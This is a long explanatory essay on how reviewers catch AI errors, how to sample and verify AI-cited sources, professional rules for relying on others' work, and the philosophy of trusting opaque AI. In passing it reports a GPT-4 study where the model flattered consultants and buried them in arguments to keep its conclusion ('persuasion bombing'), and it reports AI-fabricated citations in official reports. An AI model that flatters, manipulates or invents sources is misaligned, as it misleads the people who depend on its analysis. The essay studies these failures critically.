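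Apparent support also changed what the physicians did. When physicians began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, they kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they found no citation supporting CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they found one. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Some physicians may have rated a citation as supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. But a reviewer who confirms only that the source supports the claim may become more confident in a mistake.

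### Why reviewers miss errors

There is little direct evidence that fluent writing makes reviewers miss AI errors, though people often blame it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. A proper test would show reviewers the same error in polished and in clumsy prose.

Many AI systems also display a step-by-step account of their reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that these accounts resemble a person thinking, so users may credit the system with understanding and, if they also think it knows more than they do, leave the judgement to it. They did not measure this effect. They would discourage people from asking AI systems for reasons.

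*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested visible reasoning and found a more favourable result. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI help, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30 percent of the time, roughly as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Those who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first suggestion between 63 and 80 percent of the time.

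Part of this advantage may have come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference.

Other experiments are less encouraging about explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a secondhand account by the company Okoone, describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators judged entries to an innovation contest. Written reasons from an AI made its recommendations more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate. Perhaps reasons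 help reviewers who can find the faulty step and merely persuade those who can't. The radiologists could compare each step with an image and their own training, but the contest evaluators could not look up whether an invention would succeed.

#### Arguing with the AI

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the AI to justify it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happens next in conversations between GPT-4 and consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The study included 244 consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

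The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's replies. When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, then flattered and reassured the consultant, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider range of arguments. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

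The study measured what GPT-4 wrote, but it is less clear how often this led consultants to accept a wrong answer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the flood of data "could" overwhelm people and lead them to override their own judgement. Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable choice.

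Some models have the opposite fault and are too easily persuaded. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), an opinion attributed to a medical student persuaded Claude Sonnet 5 in 3.5 percent of cases, and one attributed to a specialist did so in 14.4 percent. An analyst who introduces himself as a housing expert may therefore get the AI to withdraw a correct claim. The analyst still has to check the claim against something outside the conversation, whether the AI defends its answer or apologises for it.

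#### Time pressure and loss of practice

*Stuck on Suggestions* measured the effect of time pressure. Its experts gave up correct judgements about 7 percent of the time with or without time pressure, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. These comparisons are descriptive because the researchers had too little suitable data left for a formal test. The results fit only partly with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which suggests that errors would be more frequent under pressure.

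Reviewers may also get worse at spotting mistakes if they stop working out answers themselves. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports this worry about trainee doctors, mainly from opinion and survey papers. The worry is reasonable, but to measure the effect, someone would have to follow reviewers for months or years rather than test them in a single session with six cases.

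### What improves detection, and what it costs

Everett and colleagues tested the common suggestion to form a judgement before looking at the AI's answer. Some doctors assessed each case before consulting the AI, while others could use it from the start. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the doctors who used AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among participants who followed the instructions, judging first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

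These results don't rule out a benefit from judging first when the AI is wrong, since the study was not designed to test that. But judging first is not enough protection. The dermatology physicians all wrote down their own answers before seeing CORA's, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted. A more certain advantage of judging first is that it leaves a record, so someone can later see whether the reviewer had their own view and what changed it.

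The reviewer should also avoid telling the AI their own view. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent where it had not. A doctor could easily have mistaken this agreement for independent confirmation.

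A second approach uses other AI models to warn the reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. They all saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of verdicts from three models from different families. The physicians given this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the individual warnings.

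Running three more models is cheap compared with hiring an economist, but somebody has to investigate the warnings. Litvak did not measure how many false alarms the pooled systems raised along with the 93 errors they found. If there were hundreds, a small newsroom could spend more time dismissing them than it would have spent reading the sources. The absence of warnings would also be weak evidence that nothing was omitted, since every system missed the same seven omissions.

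Walsh also reports other advice from the consultant study, including training staff to recognise persuasive tactics and checking facts outside the chat. The second suggestion follows from what it means to evaluate a claim, but the researchers appear to have tested neither. Training may have limited effect, since physicians in the Pakistani trial were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of it.

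### From medicine to political claims

Medical experiments apply best to claims with a definite answer that someone can look up, such as how many cities have passed a similar law, which may be even easier to check than a diagnosis. They apply less well to a forecast that a bill will lower rents, because no reviewer can compare it with the correct answer on the day the press release goes out. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. The association's analyst is a non-specialist checking a claim that is hard to corroborate, so the results for doctors probably overstate how well he would catch AI errors.

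Planted errors are also unusually common in some of these trials. A physician who receives bad advice in three cases out of six is more likely to become suspicious than an analyst whose AI system makes a serious mistake once a month. The analyst will pass on fewer errors in total, but he may catch a smaller share of them.

The doctors also had no reason to prefer one diagnosis to another, whereas a campaigner usually hopes the analysis will favour her side. She may examine an unwelcome answer closely but accept a welcome one with little checking, as West Midlands Police seem to have done with claims about Maccabi fans. Consultants choosing a clothing brand are a closer match in one respect, since their question, like hers, had no obvious right answer, but that evidence comes from a single firm and an old model.

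*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which David Rand co-wrote, found that some training and prompting methods made AI systems more persuasive by having them use large amounts of information. These methods also made the systems' claims less accurate. The experiments measured changes in people's opinions and did not ask anyone to review a document for errors. Still, a briefing packed with facts may persuade a reviewer partly because it contains more than he can check.

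The researchers faced that problem themselves. Their AI systems had produced 466,769 checkable claims, far too many to verify by hand, so they had another AI model with web search rate each one. To test those ratings, they hired two professional fact-checkers to evaluate a sample of 198 messages.

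## Checking AI analysis before endorsing it

The analyst for the tenants' association had two days to prepare a statement on the housing bill. He could not have redone the AI system's work in that time, but he could have checked the parts that the association was about to vouch for. It makes sense to start with quick checks, such as whether the study behind the main claim exists. Finding that it was invented can take less than an hour and be reason enough not to endorse the analysis.

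### Decide which claims the endorsement depends on

Suppose the AI system's briefing makes several dozen claims and cites 44 sources. For each claim, the analyst can ask whether the association would still support the bill if that claim were false. The association would change its mind if the bill failed to lower rents or made evictions easier. If 35 cities had passed similar laws instead of 40, it would correct the number and still support the bill.

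The endorser should write down the decisive claims before he checks any of them. Otherwise, when one fails, he may persuade himself that it never mattered. He should also look for each claim's assumptions. For example, "The bill will lower rents" depends on owners building on the newly opened lots and renting the apartments to ordinary tenants. The briefing may cite four studies of what happens to rents after construction but no evidence on whether anyone will build.

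### Check every source for those claims

If four studies support the rent claim, he should compare the relevant parts of all four with the AI's sentences. He should note where and when each study took place, what kind of housing it covered and how large the effect was, since a summary can leave out any of these. If the source is a newspaper story about a study, he needs to read the study itself. If a paywall keeps him from reading a paper, he should record it as unchecked.

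The record can be a simple table listing each claim, the passage that supports it and who compared the two. If a reporter later asks the endorser what he checked the rent claim against, he can answer within a minute.

### Sample the remaining sources

The other 40 sources matter less, but the association's endorsement covers them too. The invented West Ham match was almost irrelevant to the safety case in Birmingham, but it still helped discredit the police report. If the analyst can't check all 40 sources, he can check a random sample. A clean result from a larger sample is stronger evidence that the remaining sources are sound.

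South Africa's withdrawn draft policy on AI gives a realistic example. The news site iAfrica reports that at least 6 of its 67 references were false. If exactly six were false and a reviewer had checked 10 at random, the chance of missing all six would have been

(61/67) × (60/66) × … × (52/58) ≈ 0.36

Each fraction is the chance that the next reference drawn is genuine if all the earlier ones were. A sample of 20 would have missed all six about 11 percent of the time, and a sample of 30 about 2 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the reviewer needed to check 26.

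Checking a fixed share of sources, such as one in ten, is a poor rule because the chance of missing every error varies widely from one list to another. According to iAfrica, researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes among the 492 in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. One in ten would be 49 of those footnotes, and a check of that size would miss every error only 6 percent of the time. In the South African list, one in ten would be 7 references, and the check would miss every error half the time.

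The sample has to be random. The analyst can number the sources and use a random number generator, but he shouldn't take the first ten or let the AI system choose. If he finds an invented source, he should stop sampling and check every source, because he can no longer trust the rest of the list.

#### The rule of three

Suppose he finds no errors. If a share *p* of the sources is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* clean checks put the error rate below roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. After ten clean checks, the error rate could still be nearly 30 percent, while thirty put it below about 10 percent and a hundred below about 3 percent.

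The 95 percent means that if the true error rate were above 3/*n*, a random sample of *n* would contain at least one error at least 95 percent of the time. The chance that this particular briefing has an error rate below 3/*n* is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how reliable such briefings usually are.

If the analyst checks 20 of the 40 remaining sources and finds nothing wrong, the rule gives a limit of 15 percent. The rule is too cautious here because he has checked half the list. An exact calculation gives a limit of four bad sources out of 40, or 10 percent.

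The rule is too generous in another respect, because it assumes that the endorser recognises every error he looks at. That is nearly true when he checks whether a source exists, but much less so when he checks whether it supports the claim. In one experiment, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the mistakes in AI-drafted messages. If he catches a third of the errors he looks at, the limit triples from 15 to 45 percent.

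The analysis can be flawed even if every reference is accurate. The studies may come from booming cities while the bill applies to a shrinking town, and the AI system may have left out better studies. So the analyst also has to test the reasoning and search for what is missing.

### Rerun the analysis with changed wording and assumptions

In the late 1990s, American actuaries were helping to set insurance prices with earthquake and hurricane models that other specialists had built, and their profession started work on rules for such cases. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56), in effect since 2020, covers models of every kind. The tests it suggests include changing key assumptions to see whether the output moves as expected, and comparing the output with what happened in the past or with the output of another model.

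The analyst can do rough versions of these tests in an afternoon. He should treat changes of wording differently from changes of assumption, because rewording a question should not change the answer. If the AI system answers yes to both "Will this bill lower rents?" and "Will this bill raise rents?", it is agreeing with whatever the question suggests. He should start each run in a new conversation and not mention whom he works for.

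Changing an assumption, on the other hand, should usually change the answer. Suppose the system forecasts that rents will fall by 4 percent if owners build 2,000 apartments. If he halves the number of apartments, the system should forecast a smaller fall. If the forecast stays at 4 percent, the figure probably doesn't depend on the number of apartments, and he should find out where it came from.

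An endorser who repeats an AI analysis should decide beforehand how many runs to do and keep every answer, so that he can't report only the one he likes. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to drop a claim, but agreement is a much weaker reason to keep it. This is true even if he also uses a system from a different company, because both systems may have learned from many of the same documents.

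Testing the system on past cases has a similar problem. If he asks it to forecast rents in a city that passed such a law ten years ago, its training data may already include what happened there. A fairer test uses results published after the system was trained, with web search switched off.

### Consult someone able to reject the analysis

The analyst isn't an economist, so somebody else has to judge the reasoning. Auditors have detailed rules for choosing such a person, because they often need specialists to value a building or an oil field. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 620* (2009), the British regulator's edition of an international auditing standard, requires them to evaluate a specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity. IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), from the staff of the international ethics board for accountants, explains that competence is the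 expert's level of expertise and that capabilities include having enough time and resources to use it. By this standard, a housing economist who only has time to skim the briefing has the competence to judge it but lacks the capabilities.

The association also has to be willing to act on the economist's answer. IESBA warns that an accountant may feel pressure to accept an expert's work once the expert has done a significant part of it. The association will feel similar pressure if it has already booked the press conference. The analyst should therefore call the economist on the first morning and tell her who can hold back the statement if she objects.

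He should also ask whether the economist uses AI. When an expert brings in a second expert, IESBA expects the accountant to evaluate the second one too. If the economist puts the question to the same AI system and passes on its reply, her approval adds very little. She will be more useful if he asks her to name the most important studies before she sees the system's list, which also tests whether the system missed any.

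A small association that doesn't know any economists can look for one through a university or a national federation of tenants' groups. It can also send the analysis to an opponent of the bill, who wouldn't meet an auditor's standard of objectivity but has a strong motive to look for mistakes. The analyst can check the opponent's specific objections without trusting the opponent's verdict.

### Endorse, qualify or decline

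If the decisive claims pass all these checks, the association can endorse them. Often the evidence will support a narrower claim than the AI's answer, such as that similar laws lowered rents in growing cities within about five years. The association should then use the narrower claim in its press release.

An endorsement shouldn't rely on a forecast that nobody could check. The association might still support the bill because it permits more homes and keeps tenants' protection from eviction, and add that it doesn't know how much rents will change. This is more useful to the voter than a warning that "AI can make mistakes", which applies equally to every sentence.

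The association should not endorse a decisive claim that failed a check or that nobody had time to check. When an auditor finds a specialist's work inadequate, the FRC's edition requires the auditor either to agree further work with the specialist or to carry out more procedures. Publishing the claim with a caveat is not one of the options. Waiting has a downside if parliament votes tomorrow and the bill is a good one, but the association can usually say something it is sure of in the meantime.

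### Professional rules on relying on others' work

Accountants, actuaries and people who review medical research all have rules for relying on work they did not do. The accountants' rules include IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code*, which apply to any technology and, as far as possible, to future ones. For reviews of research, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of Cochrane and three similar organisations. It is based on RAISE, a set of recommendations for using AI responsibly in evidence synthesis (combining all the available studies on a question).

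| Rules | What to assess | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 620, for auditors using a specialist | The specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity; whether the findings are reasonable and fit other evidence; the assumptions, methods and source data | Nothing about the specialist in a report with a clean opinion, unless the law requires it |
| Ethics code, for accountants using the output of technology | Whether the output suits its purpose; whether the accountant, or an expert she can consult, is able to understand and explain the technology; whether it has had suitable testing | The limitations of the accountant's work, where appropriate |
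| ASOP 56, for actuaries using other people's models | The model's original purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations | The extent of reliance on other people's models and on experts; important limitations and known weaknesses |
| RAISE-based position, for authors of research reviews | Whether the AI tool is methodologically sound, how it has performed in evaluations, and whether it suits this particular review | The tool, version and date; its purpose; why its use is justified; steps taken to verify the output; the authors' interests in it; its limitations |

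None of these rules was written for campaigners who rely on a chatbot's analysis. ISA 620 defines an expert as an individual or organisation, so an AI system doesn't qualify, and the comparison with the association's analyst is only an analogy. IESBA (2026) announced in July that its staff's next technology publication would address AI.

The rules differ on what to do when the user can't assess the source. The international auditing board, IAASB (2026), has added a paragraph to ISA 620 that forbids auditors to use a specialist who lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or whose objectivity is too doubtful, in audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. IESBA's ethics code for accountants goes further and forbids them to use an outside expert's work if they can't determine whether the expert is competent, capable and objective. Actuaries with only a limited ability to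 understand someone else's model may still use it, but they must make a reasonable attempt at a basic understanding and disclose how far they relied on it.

The stricter approach suits the rent claim better. A general AI system has no known record of predicting the effects of housing bills in small towns, so the analyst can't establish that it is competent to judge one. He can still use it to find studies, because he can read and evaluate those himself. The actuaries' approach makes more sense for a model that specialists have tested for the purpose, even if the user doesn't fully understand it.

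The rules also differ on disclosure. Auditors don't mention their specialists in a clean report, apparently so that readers don't think the auditor is sharing the responsibility. When the law requires a mention, the auditor must add that the mention does not reduce the auditor's responsibility. An actuary may disclaim responsibility for an important assumption or method that someone else selected, if the report discloses this.

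Silence is defensible for auditors because readers can find out which standard they followed. The voter doesn't know what procedure the tenants' association follows, so the association should disclose its use of AI, as an actuary or a research reviewer would. It should also adopt the auditors' principle that mentioning a source doesn't shift responsibility.

Flemyng and colleagues sensibly ask authors to declare any AI use that makes or suggests judgements, such as choosing which studies to include, extracting their results or summarising the strength of the evidence. Authors generally needn't declare help with spelling or grammar. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the AI's outputs, which would let an outsider repeat the analysis.

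In the same statement, Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could also reduce errors by acting as a second reader when one person screens the summaries of studies for a rapid review. A person screening alone has an estimated 13 percent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. The analyst could likewise search for studies himself and then ask the AI system what he has missed.

### Rules for newsrooms, governments and campaigners

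Newsrooms' public rules on AI are much less extensive than the professional standards. Russell and colleagues looked for newspapers' AI policies and found that most of the newspapers they checked had no public one. Some may have internal rules, but readers can't use those to hold a newspaper accountable.

After fake citations turned up in a consultant's healthcare report for Newfoundland and Labrador, the Canadian government changed its tender terms, iAfrica reports. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Because this disclosure covers only planned uses, a buyer who wants to know what the contractor checked would also have to ask for a record of the checks when the report arrives.

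Public bodies also need a rule for their own staff. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law quoted by iAfrica, blamed ENISA's false footnotes on a process that, in her view, lacked mandatory verification and a clear rule for AI use. She was judging from outside the agency, but a written rule would at least have told staff whose job it was to check the footnotes. EU law doesn't fill this gap, because Article 50(4) can exempt a reviewed text from AI labelling without requiring the publisher to describe the review.

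A parliamentary committee could adapt the Canadian clause for everyone who submits evidence, and a party or advocacy group could adapt it for everyone who drafts its statements. The rule could fit on one page. It should name the person who checks the decisive claims and the person who can stop publication, and specify where staff keep the record. It should also require drafters to report each time whether and how they used AI, so that nobody has to decide whether a particular use is worth mentioning.

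Unlike auditors, campaigners and party advisers usually have no licence to lose, so a rule of this kind depends on their organisation's own willingness to hold back a statement that its members want to hear.

### A model disclosure

Some organizations already disclose what nobody has checked. The FRC's web page for its edition of ISA 620, for example, opens with a notice that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF, that no human has verified the conversion, and that readers should refer to the original document for the official version.

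CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), from an umbrella group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, opens with a vaguer notice. CCAB says it used AI tools "alongside human expertise and professional judgement" and accepts entire responsibility for the content. It is good that CCAB accepts responsibility, but readers can't tell from the notice whether AI suggested the conclusions or tidied the grammar, or which parts a person checked.

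A useful disclosure states what the AI did, what a human checked and what nobody checked. It should appear next to the endorsement, and it should name the AI system, its version and the date, because a later version may give a different answer. If the tenants' association had followed the steps above, it could have published something like this:

> **How we prepared this statement.** On 3 and 4 March we used [system and version] to find and summarise studies of similar housing laws and to estimate this bill's effect on rents. We asked about rents six times, with different wording and assumptions. Five answers predicted lower rents and one predicted no clear effect. All six are on our website. Our policy analyst, [name], read the four studies behind our statement that similar laws have lowered rents in growing cities. He also checked 20 of our other 40 sources, chosen at random, and found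 no errors. [Name], a housing economist with no stake in the bill, searched separately for studies and found one that the AI search had not returned. She rejected the AI's conclusion that rents would fall everywhere in the city, and we removed it. Our lawyer read the eviction clauses without using AI. We have not checked the remaining 20 sources or looked for studies in languages other than English. Nobody has tested the AI's forecast that rents will fall by 4 percent, and we do not endorse that figure. The association is responsible for this statement, including any errors that began with AI. Please send questions and corrections to [name and contact details].

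## Deciding whether to trust a claim that no human has evaluated

In its model disclosure, the tenants' association declined to endorse the AI system's forecast that rents would fall by 4 percent, because nobody had tested it. That was sensible, but nobody could always reject claims that no human has evaluated. People take umbrellas because of rain forecasts whose calculations nobody has followed, and mathematicians accept at least one famous theorem whose proof is too long for anyone to read in full.

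### Three situations

An *unchecked claim* is one that a person could have evaluated but nobody did. For example, nobody in the chain looked up the invented West Ham match, although anyone could have.

A *tested method* is one whose earlier answers people have checked against the facts, even if they can't follow how it reaches them. Nobody can check tomorrow's rain forecast today, but meteorologists can count how often it rained after they gave an 80 percent chance. If it rained about 80 percent of the time, they have good evidence that the method is reliable, and so some reason to trust tomorrow's forecast.

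An *untested method* has no such record. The 4 percent forecast came from an untested method, because nobody can retrace how the AI system arrived at it and nobody has measured how often the system is right about housing bills in small towns.

| Situation | Example | What "no human has evaluated it" means | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked claim | The West Ham match | Someone could have checked the claim and didn't | Check it, or ask the endorser to |
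| Claim from a tested method | Tomorrow's rain forecast | Nobody has checked this answer, but people know how often such answers are right | Rely on it as far as the record goes, for questions like the tested ones |
| Claim from an untested method | The 4 percent forecast | Nobody has checked this answer or knows how often such answers are right | Treat it as a suggestion to investigate |

People can easily mistake an untested method for a tested one. If a company advertises that its AI system passes university economics exams, the system has a real record, but only of answering exam questions.

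Whether an unchecked claim could have been checked also depends on time and money. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Crooked Timber, 2026) paraphrases the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who coined the term "epistemic opacity", as saying that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps of the process in time. A user might therefore weigh the benefit of the output against the time and money needed to follow the process. But some opacity would remain however long anyone had, and philosophers disagree about whether it undermines trust.

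### Koskinen's argument that there is nobody to trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from Hardwig's point that scientists depend on work they cannot check. Her argument has five steps:

1. Research teams divide their work so finely that no member can vouch for all of it, and members often lack the expertise to check each other.
2. They cope with this through trust, in a demanding sense of the word. We can trust only someone who is capable of betraying us and who can take responsibility for their choices. A machine can disappoint us, but it can't betray us.
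3. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand, provided that someone understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.
4. Many AI systems calculate so fast, and in such complex ways, that no human can fully grasp how they reach their results.
5. The system can't take responsibility, and no human understands it well enough to do so in the way that step 3 requires. At that link there is nobody to trust, and scientists rely on the system blindly.

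The trust in step 2 has some basis. Koskinen points out that scientists document their work so that others can check it later, and that peer review and training catch some mistakes. But these safeguards also depend on people, who can be lazy reviewers or keep false laboratory notebooks.

She also borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's argument that accuracy may not be enough. Researchers constantly trade one risk against another, and their colleagues must trust that these choices are acceptable. A housing economist, for example, might prefer to miss a real fall in rents than to tell tenants to expect one that doesn't happen. The economist can tell the association that this is her policy. An AI system's forecast also favours one kind of mistake over another, though perhaps nobody chose which.

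Koskinen argues that the usual account of trust in science can't explain how scientists' reliance on AI is acceptable, though she does not ask them to stop using it. She considers three ways out and thinks each conflicts with that account. Philosophers could settle for reliability and stop asking for trust. They could treat the AI as a kind of half-agent that contributes to knowledge without being responsible for it. Or they could treat the human and the AI as one extended agent, with the human taking responsibility for the whole. In the housing example, this last option would make the analyst answer for a forecast that he couldn't explain. His willingness to apologise if it fails gives the voter little reason to think the forecast is right.

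### The reply from AlphaFold2

Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) gives a counterexample from biology. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it entered a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Independent assessors compared the entrants' predictions with the laboratory results. AlphaFold2 did far better than its rivals, and the assessors could establish this without knowing how it had arrived at any of its predictions.

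Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system requires the system to be reliable, but doesn't require trust in it or in someone who understands it. In his view, tests must have convincingly shown that the system is reliable in the context at hand, and trustworthy researchers must have done the testing properly. His account therefore still depends on people, but they only need to have tested the instrument, whereas Koskinen looks for someone who understands it.

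Medicine offers some support for Ortmann. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and few people think they were wrong to. But a doctor who doesn't know how a drug works will find it harder to predict which patients it will harm.

Other critics question whether responsibility requires so much understanding. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks that much AI-based science avoids the difficulty. *Living with Uncertainty*, a later reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can be responsible for how an opaque system processes information, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in research done entirely by humans. *Why are human epistemic agents not displaced in machine learning scientific inquiries* (2026) focuses on the people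 who design and use such systems rather than on the output. This is a useful correction, because people chose the training data and decided when the system was good enough. But they did so before anyone asked about the housing bill, so they can't vouch for the answer about rents.

AlphaFold's success also creates a problem for Ortmann. Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers take most of AlphaFold's predictions at face value and use them in further modelling, for example to look for new drugs, long before anyone tests them experimentally. Ortmann can accept this where the untested proteins resemble the tested ones. But someone studying an unusual protein has to ask whether AlphaFold's record applies to it.

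Even a very reliable system may not give its users knowledge. *The epistemic cost of opacity* argues that a doctor who accepts a correct output from a reliable but opaque AI system is lucky to be right, because from his point of view the belief could easily have been false. On this account, that kind of luck rules out knowledge, though not everyone will accept so strict a definition. A voter can manage without knowledge in this sense if she has a well-founded probability, but then the association should give her the probability and its basis instead of saying it knows what will happen to rents.

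### Why a good record may not carry over

Language models and AlphaFold2 both use *deep learning*, in which a system learns from examples by adjusting very many numerical weights. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such systems but denies that past accuracy alone is enough.

Developers usually measure accuracy by holding back some of their data at random, training the system on the rest and scoring it on the part they held back. A good score shows that the system can handle new cases from the same source. But developers can often train many systems that score equally well and then behave very differently in practice. Because the systems are opaque, developers usually can't identify and discard the ones that learned accidental patterns in the data. In some fields, there are also so many different rare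 events that even a large test will miss important ones.

Suppose two AI systems predict past rents equally well. One has learned that rents fall when owners build more apartments, and the other that rents fall when a big employer leaves town. If the cities that changed their housing laws were also losing big employers, both systems would have correctly predicted lower rents there. Their predictions would differ for the voter's town, where the law is about to change but no big employer is leaving, and she could not tell from their past accuracy which system to believe.

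In Duede's view, we have reasons to trust ordinary instruments beyond their track record. We trust a mercury thermometer because mercury expands regularly with heat, and a computer simulation because it carries out a procedure that comes from an established theory. Neither reason applies to deep learning. Duede also rejects the idea that scientists could trust a deep learning system on the same grounds as they trust a human expert, and he concludes that philosophers need a new account of why such systems deserve belief.

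Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, adds that the behaviour of an instrument that learns depends on its training data and implicit assumptions as well as its design and calibration. She thinks this makes the distinction between instruments and agents less clear, since such instruments now make inferences that scientists used to make.

Duede's argument weakens Ortmann's less than it seems to. Ortmann asks for proof of reliability in a given context, and Duede explains why it is hard to know whether a new case belongs to that context. If nobody can look inside the system, testers have to include cases that differ in every way that might matter. For a housing bill, they would need to test small towns separately from large cities, and shrinking places separately from growing ones.

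Duede agrees that opacity does no harm when someone can verify the output independently, as the analyst can with a list of cities that have passed similar laws.

### Comparing AI with a human expert

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that people who demand transparency from AI compare it with ordinary people when they should compare it with specialists. We expect ordinary people to explain their decisions in terms that most people understand, but we don't expect this of specialists. A patient would need something like a doctor's training to follow her reasoning fully, but can still reasonably defer to her. Ross suggests that transparency mainly serves to show that a process is trustworthy. If people can show this in some other way, they may be justified in using an opaque system, even where the stakes are high.

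The comparison works well for the voter, to whom an economist and an AI system are equally mysterious, but less well for society as a whole. Other economists can follow the economist's reasoning and object to it, whereas Ross acknowledges that perhaps no one understands how each piece of data affected a very complex model's result.

Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) disputes the idea that non-experts may treat experts and AI systems as black boxes and trust them equally blindly because both are somewhat opaque. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply that the comparison between experts and AI systems is meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they contend that Boisseau's objections fail. They also suggest that AI may be a new case in which something can be both a scientific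 instrument and an expert. *Experts or Authorities* (2024), however, denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise.

The voter can decide how much to trust the 4 percent figure before philosophers agree on the right category, because a human economist with no record of good forecasts would not deserve much confidence about it either. The dispute matters more to her when something goes wrong, because signs of trouble that people recognise in an expert may be missing in an AI system. Lange argues that people can question a human authority who reasons incoherently or ignores the methods of her field. He thinks AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and give users no reasoning they can examine. Chatbots now often express doubt, but somebody would have to test whether they are wrong more often when they do.

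Lange also worries that a system's success may lead users to assume that its output already reflects whatever they know. This is one of his reasons for weighing AI output alongside other evidence instead of letting it replace that evidence. Suppose a caseworker at the tenants' association knows that the only large builder in town has just gone bankrupt. She shouldn't assume that the AI system's output reflects this, however good the system's record is.

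### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics is a good test for these positions because mathematicians have relied on computers for fifty years and have unusually strict standards for accepting a claim. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then found that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. The calculations took more than a thousand hours, and no human could have checked them all by hand.

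In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could in principle read all of a proof and see that it worked. Anyone who accepts the theorem also has to believe that the computer and its program worked correctly, and the evidence for that comes from experience. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius named Simon whose pronouncements are so reliable that mathematicians begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same logical form.

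Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that we are entitled to accept what a rational source presents to us as true unless we have reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement can extend to a computer's output. We need our eyes to read the output, just as we need our ears to learn a theorem from a colleague, but what we see or hear isn't part of the justification for the theorem. On this view, relying on a computer doesn't turn mathematics into an experimental science.

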